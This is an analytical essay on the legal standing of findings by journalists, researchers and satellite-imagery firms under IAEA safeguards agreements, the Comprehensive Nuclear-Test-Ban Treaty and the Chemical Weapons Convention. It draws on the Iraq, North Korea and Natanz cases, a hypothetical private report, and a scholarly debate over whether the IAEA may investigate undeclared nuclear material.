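# The legal standing of non-state information under nuclear safeguards and arms control treaties

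## The treaties, the bodies that verify them, and the meaning of legal standing

Under arms control treaties, states promise not to build, keep or test certain weapons, and international bodies check whether they comply. Much of the published evidence of breaches comes from seismologists, journalists, aid groups, companies and analysts who buy satellite images. Findings like these, which come from neither states nor the verifying bodies, are non-state information. Their legal standing under a treaty means who the treaty allows to use them, and how. That standing differs considerably between four instruments with elaborate verification systems: the comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol (which both deal with nuclear material), the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

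### The four instruments

A comprehensive safeguards agreement places all of a state's peaceful nuclear material under verification by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). The text follows a model, the IAEA document INFCIRC/153. The state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations. In a 2024 resolution, the IAEA's member states noted that inspectors should check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a state has breached its agreement. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the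 state to remedy it and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

At the end of June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, including narrower agreements with nuclear-armed states such as France and India. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists only four states without nuclear weapons that had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, according to a 2026 statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

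An Additional Protocol, modelled on INFCIRC/540, widens a safeguards agreement by requiring the state to tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear-related work and allowing inspectors to go to more places. The IAEA's members drew up the model after inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The protocol does not change the IAEA's role in verifying or the Board's role in deciding. States may decline the protocol, which matters for outside findings because many of them concern places that a state has not declared. In June 2025 the protocol was in force for 144 states, 138 of which also had a comprehensive agreement. At the end of 2024 another 47 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force.

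The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that 188 states have signed it. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), published by the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, that India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and that Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The organisation already runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations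 on a provisional basis, but it has no body that can order an inspection. That decision would belong to an Executive Council of member states, which must be elected by a conference of the parties that cannot meet until the treaty enters into force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has been in force since 29 April 1997 and has 193 parties, by the Arms Control Association's count. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance, and an Executive Council and a yearly conference of all the parties make the decisions. Israel has signed but not ratified. The OPCW (2025) reported that Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor joined.

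### Who holds rights under a treaty

A State Party is a state bound by a treaty. Strictly, a treaty that is not in force has no parties, only states that have signed or ratified it. Each verifying body has a secretariat and a governing body. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who collect and assess information and carry out inspections. The governing body, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors or the OPCW's Executive Council, is made up of member states and makes the decisions.

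Private persons hold none of these positions and usually have no rights under a treaty. A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and an international organisation, and its rights belong to the parties. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in a dispute about railway officials in Danzig that a treaty does not by itself create rights for individuals, though states can create such rights if they intend to. They did so in the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a person to take a government to court.

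The arms control treaties contain nothing similar in their clauses on suspected breaches. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives only States Parties the right to ask for clarification or request an inspection. The test-ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, mentions private persons mainly as people whom each state must prevent from setting off nuclear explosions. Part of the reason is probably accountability. An inspection on suspicion can take foreign inspectors into military sites, and both treaties penalize a state that abuses the right to request one. Under the chemical convention, the state may have to bear some of the inspection's cost. Under the test-ban treaty, it may lose the right for a time, a penalty that could not apply to a private group because it has no such right.

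The IAEA is itself a party to each safeguards agreement, so it holds rights of its own against the state, and its staff can raise a question without waiting for another government. Under the other two treaties, by contrast, a State Party generally starts the formal steps against a suspected violator.

The legal standing of information is separate from that of its author. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. The agency lawfully uses such images to plan inspections, but the companies that sell them have no right to address the Board or to learn what the analysts concluded. An opportunity to speak does not amount to a right either. At a 2005 conference on the test-ban treaty, private experts urged the nuclear-weapon states to adopt confidence-building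 measures at their test sites. Some states dismissed the idea as premature, according to the Arms Control Association, and no rule required them to do more.

### Four legal uses of a finding

Commentators often write that a treaty body "can use" outside evidence. This phrase covers four acts, and permission for one does not imply permission for the next.

*Assessing* a finding means testing it against other information and using the result to inform a view of the state or decide where to look next. Secretariats do this, and it places no duty on the state. For example, in February 2026 a US official, Christopher Yeaw, said that China had carried out a nuclear test with a magnitude of about 2.75 at Lop Nur, its former test site, on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, replied that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart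 (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so the data alone could not establish the cause. Data from civilian seismic networks were also inconclusive. Under the test-ban treaty, a state must answer another's request for clarification within 48 hours. But no government can invoke this procedure until the treaty enters into force, so China was not bound to answer questions about the event.

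*Asking a formal question* about a finding means sending a clarification request, which the other state has a legal duty to answer. Diplomats can also ask about a newspaper story informally, but that creates no duty to reply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state has 10 days to answer and must provide enough information to resolve the doubt. The right to ask does not include a right to inspect. Under the test-ban treaty, a state could ask about any matter that causes concern, but it could request an inspection only on the basis of data from the treaty's monitoring stations or its own technical means. A press report could therefore justify a question but would not, alone, support an inspection.

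In practice, too, the IAEA can raise questions without getting access, even where it has the right to inspect. In June 2026, its director general told the Board that Iran had not engaged with the agency on unresolved safeguards questions during the reporting period (IAEA, 2026). By then, inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian nuclear facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025. The war partly explains this, since the agency itself halted all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the fighting.

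*Demanding an inspection* on a finding means citing it as the reason to send inspectors to a particular place, where the state has already agreed by treaty to allow such inspections. The inspectors report facts but do not judge compliance. Under the chemical convention, for example, the Executive Council considers whether anyone broke the rules after the inspectors report what they found. Years can pass between an inspection and a finding of non-compliance. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited three undeclared locations in Iran, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. The IAEA Board adopted resolutions on Iran in 2020, 2022 and 2024 before it found the country in non-compliance in June 2025.

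*Relying on a finding in a ruling* means that a governing body or a court treats the finding as part of the proof when deciding whether a state has broken its obligations. This use has the most serious consequences for the state, and the rules cover it least. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of Iran "based on all information available", according to IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). That wording does not exclude information from any author. Even so, when the director general presented the result, he cited particles his own inspectors had collected.

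### Kinds of information

A finding's category depends on who produced it and how it reached the verifier. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* divides the agency's safeguards-relevant information into what the state supplies, what the agency produces itself, and everything else. Non-state findings belong to the last group, which has two main parts.

Open-source information is information that anyone can lawfully obtain. The IAEA's examples include government documents, scientific papers, operators' publications and commercial satellite images. Third-party information is given to the agency voluntarily. The IAEA says that it makes up a very small share of the total and that staff validate it and check it against other information. The IAEA describes the providers as states and organisations, but a private individual who writes to the agency is doing much the same thing.

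National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as spy satellites and seismic arrays. The test-ban treaty expressly protects their use, provided that the state respects international law. An intelligence report based on these tools also becomes third-party information once a government gives it to the IAEA.

In a whistleblower disclosure, an insider reveals what an employer or government wanted to keep secret. The clarification and inspection clauses of the chemical and test-ban treaties do not single out such disclosures, so verifiers tend to class them by how they arrive. A letter to the IAEA is third-party information, and a newspaper interview is open-source. This classification matters less than whether the state is bound by the relevant agreement. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of its interior to the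 *Sunday Times*. Israel had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the IAEA had no declaration to check them against.

The legal categories are harder to apply when a government presents private research as its own. Suppose that a foreign ministry removes a private group's name from its satellite analysis and sends the analysis to a verifier. This makes little legal difference to the IAEA, which may consider the analysis either way, but analysts who have already read the published version may mistake the ministry's copy for independent confirmation and count one finding twice. Under the test-ban treaty, the change of label could determine whether the analysis can support an inspection request, because a request may rest on national technical means and the treaty has no matching clause for private research. A government might argue that checking and adopting the analysis makes it the government's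 own. The obvious reply is that the treaty refers to information "obtained by" national means, and adopting a finding does not change how anyone obtained it.

### The example report

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A private research group, with no government funding and no inside source, publishes a report on a state that belongs to the relevant treaty. Commercial satellite images taken over 14 months show a large building going up beside a fertiliser works, with its own power line, heavy ventilation and a second fence. Shipping records bought from a trade-data firm show that a company at the same address imported corrosion-resistant pumps and valves. The group concludes that the state is hiding a facility.

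The facility is an undeclared uranium enrichment plant in the safeguards case and a nerve agent factory in the Chemical Weapons Convention case. The test-ban treaty bans explosions, not buildings, so that case requires a different site and a bolder claim. Here the images show a tunnel in a remote hillside, the cargo is drilling and measuring equipment, and the group asserts that a small nuclear explosion has already taken place inside.

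The evidence is decent but incomplete. Anyone can buy the same images and check the dates and coordinates, but the images don't show what is under the roof, and pumps of that type also have ordinary industrial uses. The group sends copies to the secretariat and to several foreign ministries. The accused government replies that the building is a warehouse, or that the tunnel is a mine, and declines to say more.

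## What the IAEA may use under a comprehensive safeguards agreement

A comprehensive safeguards agreement sets out what the state must report, where inspectors may go and what the Board may do if the inspectors cannot complete their work. It does not list permitted evidence, so IAEA staff are largely free to read what they like, including a private group's report. The legal limits matter once staff want the state to answer a question or open a building.

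### The Statute and the model agreement

Under Article VIII.A of the IAEA Statute, the treaty that created the agency, members "should" give the agency whatever information they judge would be helpful to it, so a government may keep evidence about a neighbour to itself. Under Article VIII.B, members "shall" hand over scientific results that they obtained with the agency's assistance. Article VIII covers only members, and has no rule for or against accepting information from anyone else.

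The article is an awkward basis for using secret tips, because paragraph C requires the agency to assemble what members supply and make it available in an accessible form. That requirement suits reactor research better than intelligence photographs. The safeguards agreement is a stronger basis, because it gives the IAEA a task it could hardly perform using only the information the state provides.

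The model for these agreements is a booklet, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which the Board asked the director general to use as the basis for negotiations. The model binds nobody by itself. Each state's own agreement does, and the standard agreements follow the model closely. The provisions that bear most directly on outside information are these:

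| Provision | What it provides | Does it limit sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, Article VIII.A | Members should give the IAEA information they judge helpful | No, but it covers only members |
| Model, paragraph 2 | The IAEA has the right and duty to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities | No |
| Paragraph 18 | The Board may call on a state to take "essential and urgent" action without delay | No, but the Board acts on a report from the director general |
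| Paragraph 19 | The Board may report a state to the UN if the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion | Only by relevance, and the information must reach the Board through the director general |
| Paragraph 69 | The state must clarify its reports at the IAEA's request | No, but the request must concern a report the state has made |
| Paragraph 73 | The IAEA may make a special inspection if the state's information is not adequate | Disputed, since it mentions only information from the state and from routine inspections |
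| Paragraph 77 | The state and the IAEA consult about a special inspection and agree on access | No |

Paragraph 2 is the main basis for using non-state information. It covers "all" material in peaceful activities, and a state that hides a plant will not list it, so the IAEA cannot rely on declarations alone. Paragraph 8 limits the agency to requiring the minimum information it needs, but that rule protects the state from excessive demands and does not apply to information that a satellite company or research group volunteers. Some governments read the agreement more narrowly and hold that the IAEA must work from what states declare.

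A state's duty to answer the IAEA's questions is narrow. Under paragraph 69, a state must amplify or clarify "any report" if the agency asks, whether a newspaper or an inspector's notebook prompted the request. But a building that the state never mentioned does not appear in any report. The agency can still ask whether the state's inventory is complete, because that question is about a report, but a state that answers "yes" has arguably complied. Paragraph 20 is broader and obliges both sides to consult, if either asks, on any question about how the agreement applies, but it does not specify what the state must disclose.

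Under paragraphs 18 and 19, the Board acts on what the director general reports, so a private group cannot formally place its findings before the Board. A government with a seat on the Board could read the findings aloud in debate, but the formal basis for action would still be the director general's report. The Statute also forbids the director general and staff to take instructions from outside the Agency. They may accept a tip from anyone, but they must decide for themselves whether to act on it.

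### Special inspections and what follows a refusal

During routine inspections under a comprehensive agreement, IAEA inspectors visit agreed points at declared facilities. To go elsewhere, the IAEA generally needs the state's invitation, an Additional Protocol or a special inspection. The model agreement defines an inspection as special if it goes beyond the routine inspection effort, involves information or places outside the normal access, or does both.

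The IAEA may conduct a special inspection in two situations. The first is when the state has filed a special report, for instance about a loss of material. The second is when the agency considers that the information the state has made available, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for the agency to fulfil its responsibilities. Outside findings can matter in the second situation because the IAEA reads the text as specifying which information must be inadequate, but not how the agency may establish that. A stricter reading would have the agency examine only the state's information, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether that information is adequate without comparing it with something else. A declaration may be consistent and still omit a factory, and the gap becomes visible only when somebody produces a picture of the factory.

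The agency and the state must first consult "forthwith", and the agency may then have access to additional places only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state may ask the Board to consider the question and may take part in the discussion. Either side may take an unresolved dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both. If one side fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days, the other may ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

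Paragraph 18 is meant to stop a state from using these procedures to delay. Once the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it may call on the state to provide it at once, even if arbitration has begun. If the state still refuses, inspectors have no power to force entry. The Board can then find under paragraph 19 that the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion, and may report the state to the UN. The Board must first weigh how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The state cannot take this finding to arbitration.

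The Board therefore needs only to conclude that the agency cannot rule out diversion; it does not need proof that the state diverted anything. This helps a verifier who begins with an incomplete outside report, because the state's refusal to clear up the doubt can matter more than the report itself.

In Iran, outside information has done little to replace the access that the state withholds. After the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA continued to monitor Iran's nuclear sites through commercial satellite images and open sources (IAEA, 2025). But in January 2026 the agency told Iran that, without declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). Satellite images can show a new road or a repaired roof, but inspectors cannot use them to account for uranium in a storage tunnel. As of 19 November 2026, Iran had still not admitted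 inspectors to the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

Special inspections are rare. The Washington Institute, writing after North Korea's 2009 nuclear test, counted only two attempts, one in Romania and one in North Korea. In May 1992 Romania's new government asked the IAEA to investigate unreported plutonium experiments from the Ceaușescu years. The director general reported the results in September, and few people noticed.

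### Iraq and the Board's first decisions

Before 1991, the IAEA made little use of paragraph 2's broad wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, inspectors checked for undeclared production at declared facilities, especially research reactors. They did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

Iraq exposed the weakness of that approach. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council's ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and IAEA inspectors used intelligence from member states in their work there. Satellite images and a defector's account helped lead them to undeclared equipment for enriching uranium with large magnets. The episode is a limited legal precedent because the inspectors' powers came from the Security Council and far exceeded those in any safeguards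 agreement. It still had a considerable effect on the agency's ordinary work. In the same year, the secretariat told the Board that it was using public information and information that states had gathered by national means, and the Department of Safeguards set up a unit to analyse open sources.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections in states with comprehensive agreements, and that it had a right to additional information and access to additional places. The Board expected such inspections to be rare. The word "reaffirmed" mattered legally because the Board was stating what existing agreements already meant, without asking any state to sign a new one. A state that disagrees can point out that the Board's 35 member governments cannot rewrite a treaty by interpreting it. But the parties to each agreement gave the Board responsibility for many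 decisions under it, so its interpretation carries corresponding weight.

That month the Board also asked states to send the agency the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they had to do so only shortly before nuclear material arrived. After the change, an outside observer's photographs of an empty, half-built enrichment plant could show a breach where they might have shown none under the older rule.

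### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992 and submitted its first inventory in May. Inspectors arrived with some suspicion. In an oral history recorded by PNNL, a US national laboratory, an inspector who worked on the case remembers the country as "a little bit suspected of being not quite right".

North Korea declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. The agency's samples pointed instead to several operations over several years. Plutonium produces americium as it ages, so the proportion of americium indicates when the plutonium was last purified. Samples of the waste also did not match the plutonium that inspectors had been shown. North Korea might therefore have had more plutonium than it declared, but the samples could not establish how much.

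Waste from the plant could help settle the question. The United States gave the agency satellite images of two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold such waste. The images suggested that someone had tried to disguise the sites. North Korea had not declared either site as nuclear and said both were military. Time's *Bomb Brigades* reported that the agency had threatened to press for a special inspection with Security Council backing.

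On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the director general, formally requested that inspection. North Korea refused, and later that month the secretariat showed the images to the Board in a closed session. On 25 February the Board, using the language of paragraph 18, decided that access to the two sites was essential and urgent, and gave North Korea a month to comply. In March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, concluded that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion, and referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but inspectors never got the access they had requested.

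The agency took and analysed the samples through its own procedures, and the results gave it grounds to regard North Korea's information as inadequate. The images showed it where to look, but they probably would not have sufficed alone, since a photograph of a suspected waste store cannot date a batch of plutonium.

A government supplied the images, and in 1993 hardly anyone else could have, because nobody sold satellite images of comparable sharpness. Neither paragraph 73 nor paragraph 77 requires the supplier to be a government, so a private company's images could legally play the same part today. The political difference may be large, because the United States held a seat on the Board and could argue for its evidence there, whereas a research group would need the director general or a friendly government to do so. North Korea accused the agency of serving American intelligence, and private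 images might have made that charge harder to sustain.

### From Programme 93+2 to Natanz

The secretariat then made this emergency practice routine. A 1995 IAEA report linked the reforms to the discoveries in Iraq and the dispute with North Korea, but also to the agency's success in verifying South Africa's declared inventory. The reform plan, called Programme 93+2, had two parts. Part 1 contained measures the agency could take under its existing agreements, including better analysis of information from all sources. Part 2 contained measures that required new legal authority, which became the Additional Protocol. This division is among the best evidence that the IAEA believed it could read outside information without new consent from states, but needed their consent to go to many more places. In 1995 the agency also produced its first State Evaluation Report, an internal assessment that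 brings together what it knows about one country.

The Natanz case tested this system with a source that had strong political motives. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building a nuclear fuel plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The group was the political arm of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, which wanted to overthrow the Iranian government and which the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. Commentators have long suspected that an intelligence service supplied the information, so the information may have been less independent than it looked.

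The group was right about the location but imprecise about the purpose. In December 2002, before any inspector had seen the site, another private organisation identified the purpose more precisely. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research body in Washington, published commercial satellite images and argued that Natanz was probably a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges.

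The agency had already raised the matter in September 2002, when its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, met Iran's vice-president during the General Conference in Vienna. ElBaradei asked whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran agreed to a visit, which was delayed from October to February 2003. When ElBaradei arrived, Iran told him about two enrichment plants at Natanz: a pilot plant close to completion and a far larger one under construction.

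ElBaradei's June 2003 report to the Board attributed the September question to media reports from August 2002 and did not name the exile group. It then described what Iran had told the agency and what inspectors had found. In reports later that year, the agency likewise treated claims about Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop that the group had also named, as open-source allegations to investigate. It based its conclusions on samples, records and Iranian admissions. Iran initially refused to allow sampling at the workshop. When inspectors took samples in August 2003, they found particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

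The press conference did not trigger any procedure in the safeguards agreement. ElBaradei asked his question at a meeting, Iran chose to answer it, and the agency never requested a special inspection. The construction at Natanz was not clearly a breach either. Iran's agreement with the IAEA had been in force since 1974, but Iran did not accept the Board's 1992 request for early design information until February 2003, during the visit or within days of it. It could therefore argue that its duty to declare the plant had not arisen before then. The exiles' claim did lead inspectors to breaches the exiles had not described, which ElBaradei reported in June. The main one was that Iran had not reported uranium it imported in 1991 or what it had done with it.

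In 2005 the General Conference, which includes all of the agency's members, invited states to supply data on nuclear trade, such as suspicious purchase enquiries and exports they had refused to license. Its resolution followed the exposure of the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold centrifuge technology to Iran and others. Information about nuclear trade often starts with private companies, since a vacuum pump maker may receive an odd order before any government hears of it. The resolution gave this information political backing, but it invited only states to supply it and did not require them to do so. That year, the secretariat also told the Board that it used open-source information to assess whether declarations were correct and complete.

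### The director general's 2014 account

By 2013 several governments were questioning the director general about the "state-level concept", the practice of assessing a country's nuclear activities as a whole. After six technical meetings with member states, he replied in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which remains the fullest official description of how the agency handles outside information. By its own terms, it is a report to the Board and creates no new rights. The General Conference welcomed its clarifications again in 2024, and the secretariat was still working from it in 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

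The 2014 document divides information into the same three classes as the IAEA's public website: information from the state, from the agency itself, and from third parties. Its definition of third parties is broader and expressly includes "individuals", so it is the better authority for a lone researcher who wants to submit a finding.

Agency staff with the right expertise first assess outside information for the credibility of its source, its technical accuracy and its relevance to safeguards. The document gives the example of a published article on uranium conversion. Analysts would ask whether the journal is reputable, whether the results contain technical flaws and whether the experiments used nuclear material. They take the article no further if it is not relevant to safeguards. If it is, a group responsible for the country concerned compares it with everything else the agency knows.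 Several layers of managers and a departmental committee then review the group's evaluation.

Corroboration is especially important for third-party information. The IAEA acknowledged that some of the information it had received from third parties lacked credibility and some proved accurate. It had used such information to follow up with "several States" about whether their declarations were correct and complete. It always contacted the state concerned first. Depending on the answer, it might take no further action, send another letter or seek an inspection. It also informs the Board if there are credible signs of work related to nuclear weapons.

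Contacting the state first is fair to the accused, but it can be difficult when the source is secret. For years the agency questioned Iran about documents, largely from member states' intelligence services, that described possible weapons research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), ElBaradei offered in September 2008 to discuss ways for Iran to show that the work was not nuclear while protecting its conventional military secrets. Iran did not provide the information he wanted. In 2011 the Board called for more intensive dialogue, and officials began another long series of meetings in 2012. The process was difficult partly because some suppliers would not let the agency give Iran copies of the documents, which allowed Iran to dismiss them as forgeries it could not examine. Published findings avoid this problem because the agency can show the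 state a private group's report, with its images and coordinates, and ask for an explanation.

The mix of information the IAEA relies on also varies by country. In a state with large nuclear facilities, it relies mainly on the state's accounts and inspection results. A state with little or no nuclear material may qualify for a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual duties. The agency then relies more on other countries' export reports and on open sources. In June 2025, 99 states had such protocols in operation, and 13 of them still used an older version that suspends even the initial inventory report and the agency's right to verify in the country. The IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions for those 13. An outside finding about one of them could be unusually valuable to the agency, which would have very little information of its own to compare it with.

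The quantities in the 2014 document are now mainly of historical interest. At that time the agency received about 700,000 accounting entries a year from states, compared with about 150 reports of refused nuclear-related purchase enquiries, and had contracts with about 20 suppliers of satellite images. Its purchases of images have since grown quickly. By the IAEA's own count, it acquired 1,264 in 2020 and 1,768 in 2023. The 2025 figure is more than 2,800. The agency also uses machine learning to find open-source items, which analysts then check for relevance. These changes do not mean that it relies more on private findings, because when the agency interprets an image it has bought, only the data comes from outside and the conclusion is its own.

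### The example report under a comprehensive agreement

If the state with the building beside the fertiliser works has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA may still assess the research group's report. The report is open-source information because the group published it, and third-party information because the group also sent the IAEA a copy. The IAEA may treat it as either without the accused state's permission, and the group needs no official status.

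Analysts would probably start with the evidence they can check themselves, by buying their own images of the site, checking the dates of construction and looking for details the group missed, such as cooling equipment. The shipping records are harder to test, because a trade-data firm may have copied a customs entry wrongly. Reports of refused exports could help. If another government had blocked a sale of centrifuge parts to the same company, the group's case would look much stronger.

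If the agency is still concerned, it writes to the state, which replies that the building is a warehouse. Under the comprehensive agreement, routine inspectors have no right to enter because no nuclear material has been declared at the site. The state could invite them in, as Iran eventually did at Natanz. Otherwise the agency would have to seek a special inspection, and it might well hesitate. In North Korea it had its own measurements contradicting the state's account, whereas here it would have only images of a roof and a list of pumps. The agreement does not require physical samples, so a request would be lawful if the agency considered the state's explanation inadequate. However, the director general would have to defend that judgement before a Board that might include the accused state's allies.

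If a state has accepted the early-design rule, it must inform the agency once it decides to build an enrichment plant. Evidence of construction could support a charge of failing to declare, even if the building is empty. Under the older rule, the agency might have to wait until uranium was about to arrive.

The group cannot require the state to reply or the agency to inquire, and it may not learn what happened to its report. Paragraph 5 of the model agreement forbids the agency to pass information obtained in implementing the agreement to "any State, organization or person", with narrow exceptions for the Board and for staff who need it. Even if the group is right, it might hear nothing until a report to the Board, perhaps years later, mentions the site without naming the group.

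## The argument that the IAEA must keep to what states declare

The private group's report about the building beside the fertiliser works is useful to the IAEA only if the agency is allowed to look into places a state has not declared. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, argued in 2012 that a comprehensive safeguards agreement on its own gives the agency almost no role in such places.

### Joyner's case

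In a report on Iran dated 30 August 2012, the IAEA's director general stated that the agency was still verifying that Iran had not diverted its declared nuclear material. But because Iran was not cooperating as required, the agency could not give credible assurance that the country had no undeclared material, and so could not conclude that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Joyner discussed this passage in Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate*. Of the three tests, he accepted only the first, on declared material, as lawful. He wrote that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, by applying the other two.

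Joyner's (2012) first premise is that the agency has only the powers that states gave it in its Statute and in each safeguards agreement. Iran had signed but not ratified an Additional Protocol, so only its 1974 agreement applied. The Security Council ordered Iran in 2006 to cooperate with the agency, but Joyner replied that one international organisation cannot enlarge the powers of another.

Paragraph 2 of the model agreement gives the agency a right and duty to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material, but "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Those terms describe how a state keeps records, reports its material and admits inspectors to agreed points in declared facilities. Joyner concluded that the agency's mandate extends no further than these procedures. His *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014) allowed one exception, the special inspection, through which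 the agency can raise any question about undeclared material and seek the state's permission to look.

Finally, he denied that the Board's practice could fill the gap. Since 2010 the agency had claimed, in a footnote to its reports on Iran, that the Board had repeatedly confirmed a duty to check whether declarations are complete. Joyner answered that a safeguards agreement has two parties, and that the governing body of one cannot settle what the agreement means. He also checked the source cited in the footnote, the minutes of a Board meeting in March 1995. They showed that the chairman had read out a summing-up, after which the Philippines and China complained and Brazil expressed reservations.

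He thought the Additional Protocol confirmed all this, because if the agency could already search for undeclared material, states would not have needed to negotiate a protocol for that purpose.

If Joyner is right, the agency could legally use a report about a hidden plant only to request a special inspection. Being unable to rule the plant out would not entitle staff to withhold a favourable conclusion. They could still make full use of photographs of lorries removing fuel from a declared reactor. Because the rule would restrict what the agency may investigate, it would apply to images from a government's spy satellites as much as to a newspaper report.

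### The replies

In late 2012 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a three-round debate between Joyner, the former US official Christopher Ford and the verification specialist Andreas Persbo.

Ford (2012), in *"All" materials means all materials*, relied on the word "all" in paragraph 2, which Joyner's reading would reduce to whatever a state chose to report. On that reading, Iran could not have been in breach when it secretly converted uranium and separated plutonium, because it had declared neither activity. It could even free its enrichment plants from safeguards by removing them from its declaration.

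Joyner objected that Ford's quotation had left out the words "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Without that limit, he argued, inspectors could go anywhere in Iran by any means and demand that the government prove a negative. In *IAEA Legal Standards*, Ford (2012) replied that he was not claiming this. He said the agreement makes the agency responsible for all material but gives it too little access, and the protocol was meant to provide more. He added that better access protects honest states, because the Board can report a state without proof of diversion and, when access is limited, might report one that had done nothing wrong.

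In *Agreements should be kept*, Persbo (2012) borrowed Hans Blix's comparison to a tax inspector, who checks that the income on a return is correct but may also check whether the taxpayer left some out. In the final round, Persbo asked why the agreement would provide for special inspections if it dealt only with declared material. He also corrected Joyner, noting that the agency had never said all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. It had said only that Iran had not diverted what it declared, and it had reached a similarly limited conclusion about more than 50 other states.

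The drafting history also favours the agency. Laura Rockwood, who worked on safeguards law at the IAEA from 1985 to 2013, described in her article for the Arms Control Association how a committee open to all member states negotiated the model agreement in 1970 and 1971. The committee rejected one state's proposal that safeguards "shall be concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". Joyner cites the IAEA's official history against Rockwood, but it fits her account fairly well. The history describes how the delegations from Euratom, the European nuclear community, won limits on where inspectors could go during routine inspections, but accepted that those limits would not apply to a special inspection that the Board considered urgent and essential.

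Later practice supports the same conclusion. In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference asked the director general to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory, and the Board used similar words about North Korea in February 1993. These decisions came before anyone had proposed a protocol, so Joyner's reading of the chairman's 1995 summing-up as a call for the future protocol cannot explain them. Persbo found no record that any state, including Iran, had objected when the General Conference endorsed checks on completeness.

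### Which premises survive

Joyner is largely right about the source of the agency's powers, and the agency accepts most of his point. In its 2014 document, for instance, the IAEA said that neither side gained new rights or obligations. Barry Kellman, another law professor, replied that the Security Council had bound Iran to take whatever steps the agency required. Even if he is right, that order does not affect other states' agreements.

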